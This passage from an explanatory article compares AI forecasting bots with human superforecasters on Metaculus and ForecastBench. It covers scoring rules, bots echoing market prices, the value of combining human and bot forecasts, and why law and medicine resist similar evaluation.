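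Adding bots to a team helps only if the added bots are good. In summer, Wilson found that a team of all 274 bots trailed the Pros by 12.08 points. A vendor who says "AI matches the Pros" is therefore making a claim about the top ten bots as a team, which Metaculus chose by their scores on other questions. Buying any one of those bots wouldn't give the budget office the accuracy of the ten combined.

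The results also varied by question type. In spring the bot team scored 3.47 points above the Pros on numeric questions, 2.51 below on yes-or-no questions, and 5.02 below on multiple-choice questions. There were only nine multiple-choice questions, so that last figure means little. The Pros won 64% of all the questions, but many of the bots' wins were larger.

ForecastBench has different problems. It compares one AI system with the median of a crowd, which favors the people, as a reader of the Institute's October 2025 report pointed out. But on questions taken from prediction markets, the systems can see the market's price. *The copier line* calculates that 442 of 527 entrants scored worse than the price they saw, and that none demonstrably beat it. An AI that repeats market prices could score very well and still be useless to the budget office, which can look up the price for free and has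 many questions that no market covers.

### Do people still add anything?

Good Judgment holds that the best forecasts come from superforecasters and AI together. The contests don't test this directly, but the scoring rule gives it some support. Suppose the Pros give an event a 60% chance and the bots give it 80%. On Metaculus' scale, a forecast of 70%, the average of the two, scores 1 point above the average of the two teams' scores if the event happens, and 6 points above if it doesn't. Under a logarithmic score, the average of two different forecasts always scores higher than the average of their scores. So if two teams are equally accurate over a season but sometimes disagree, their averaged forecasts will outscore both.

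People can therefore improve on bots that are as good as they are. But a second team of equally good bots would do the same if it disagreed with the first as often as people do, and it would probably cost less than giving ten experts three days for each question. Metaculus could measure the benefit by averaging the two teams' past forecasts and scoring the result.

De Neufville also says that top human forecasters already use AI. If the Pros did, the contest partly compared people using AI with AI alone, and the people's contribution was too small to detect.

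Good Judgment cites a Financial Times comparison as evidence of better human judgment. Before the Federal Reserve's September 2025 meeting, superforecasters gave an interest rate cut a 100% chance, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI at one point fell below 90%. The Fed did cut rates. But we can't tell from one cut whether 100% was a better forecast than 92%. Metaculus' scoring rule also gives an infinitely bad score to a forecaster who says 100% and is wrong.

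### Why law and medicine are harder

A forecast is already a number with a deadline, so the staff don't have to turn vague testimony into something they can score. People and bots can answer the same question without affecting what happens, and no judge has to decide whose work is better. The bots' builders can do little to slant the result if the questions are new and somebody else chooses them. Hobbyists built seven of the ten best bots in spring.

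Few of these checks are possible in law or medicine. If a client settles on a lawyer's advice, nobody sees how the trial would have gone. A doctor's treatment changes what happens to the patient, so researchers need randomly assigned groups to measure its effect. They also can't let an untested AI make dangerous mistakes just to count them. A bad contract clause may not cost anyone money for ten years, and by then the AI that wrote it will be out of date.

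Even for forecasters, the scores measure only part of the job. Good Judgment's clients also need someone to decide which questions to ask, and de Neufville argues that a probability is little use to a decision maker without the reasons behind it. The budget office could use the contests to choose who estimates the chance of a recession, but it would need a different test to choose who advises it on which risks to worry about.
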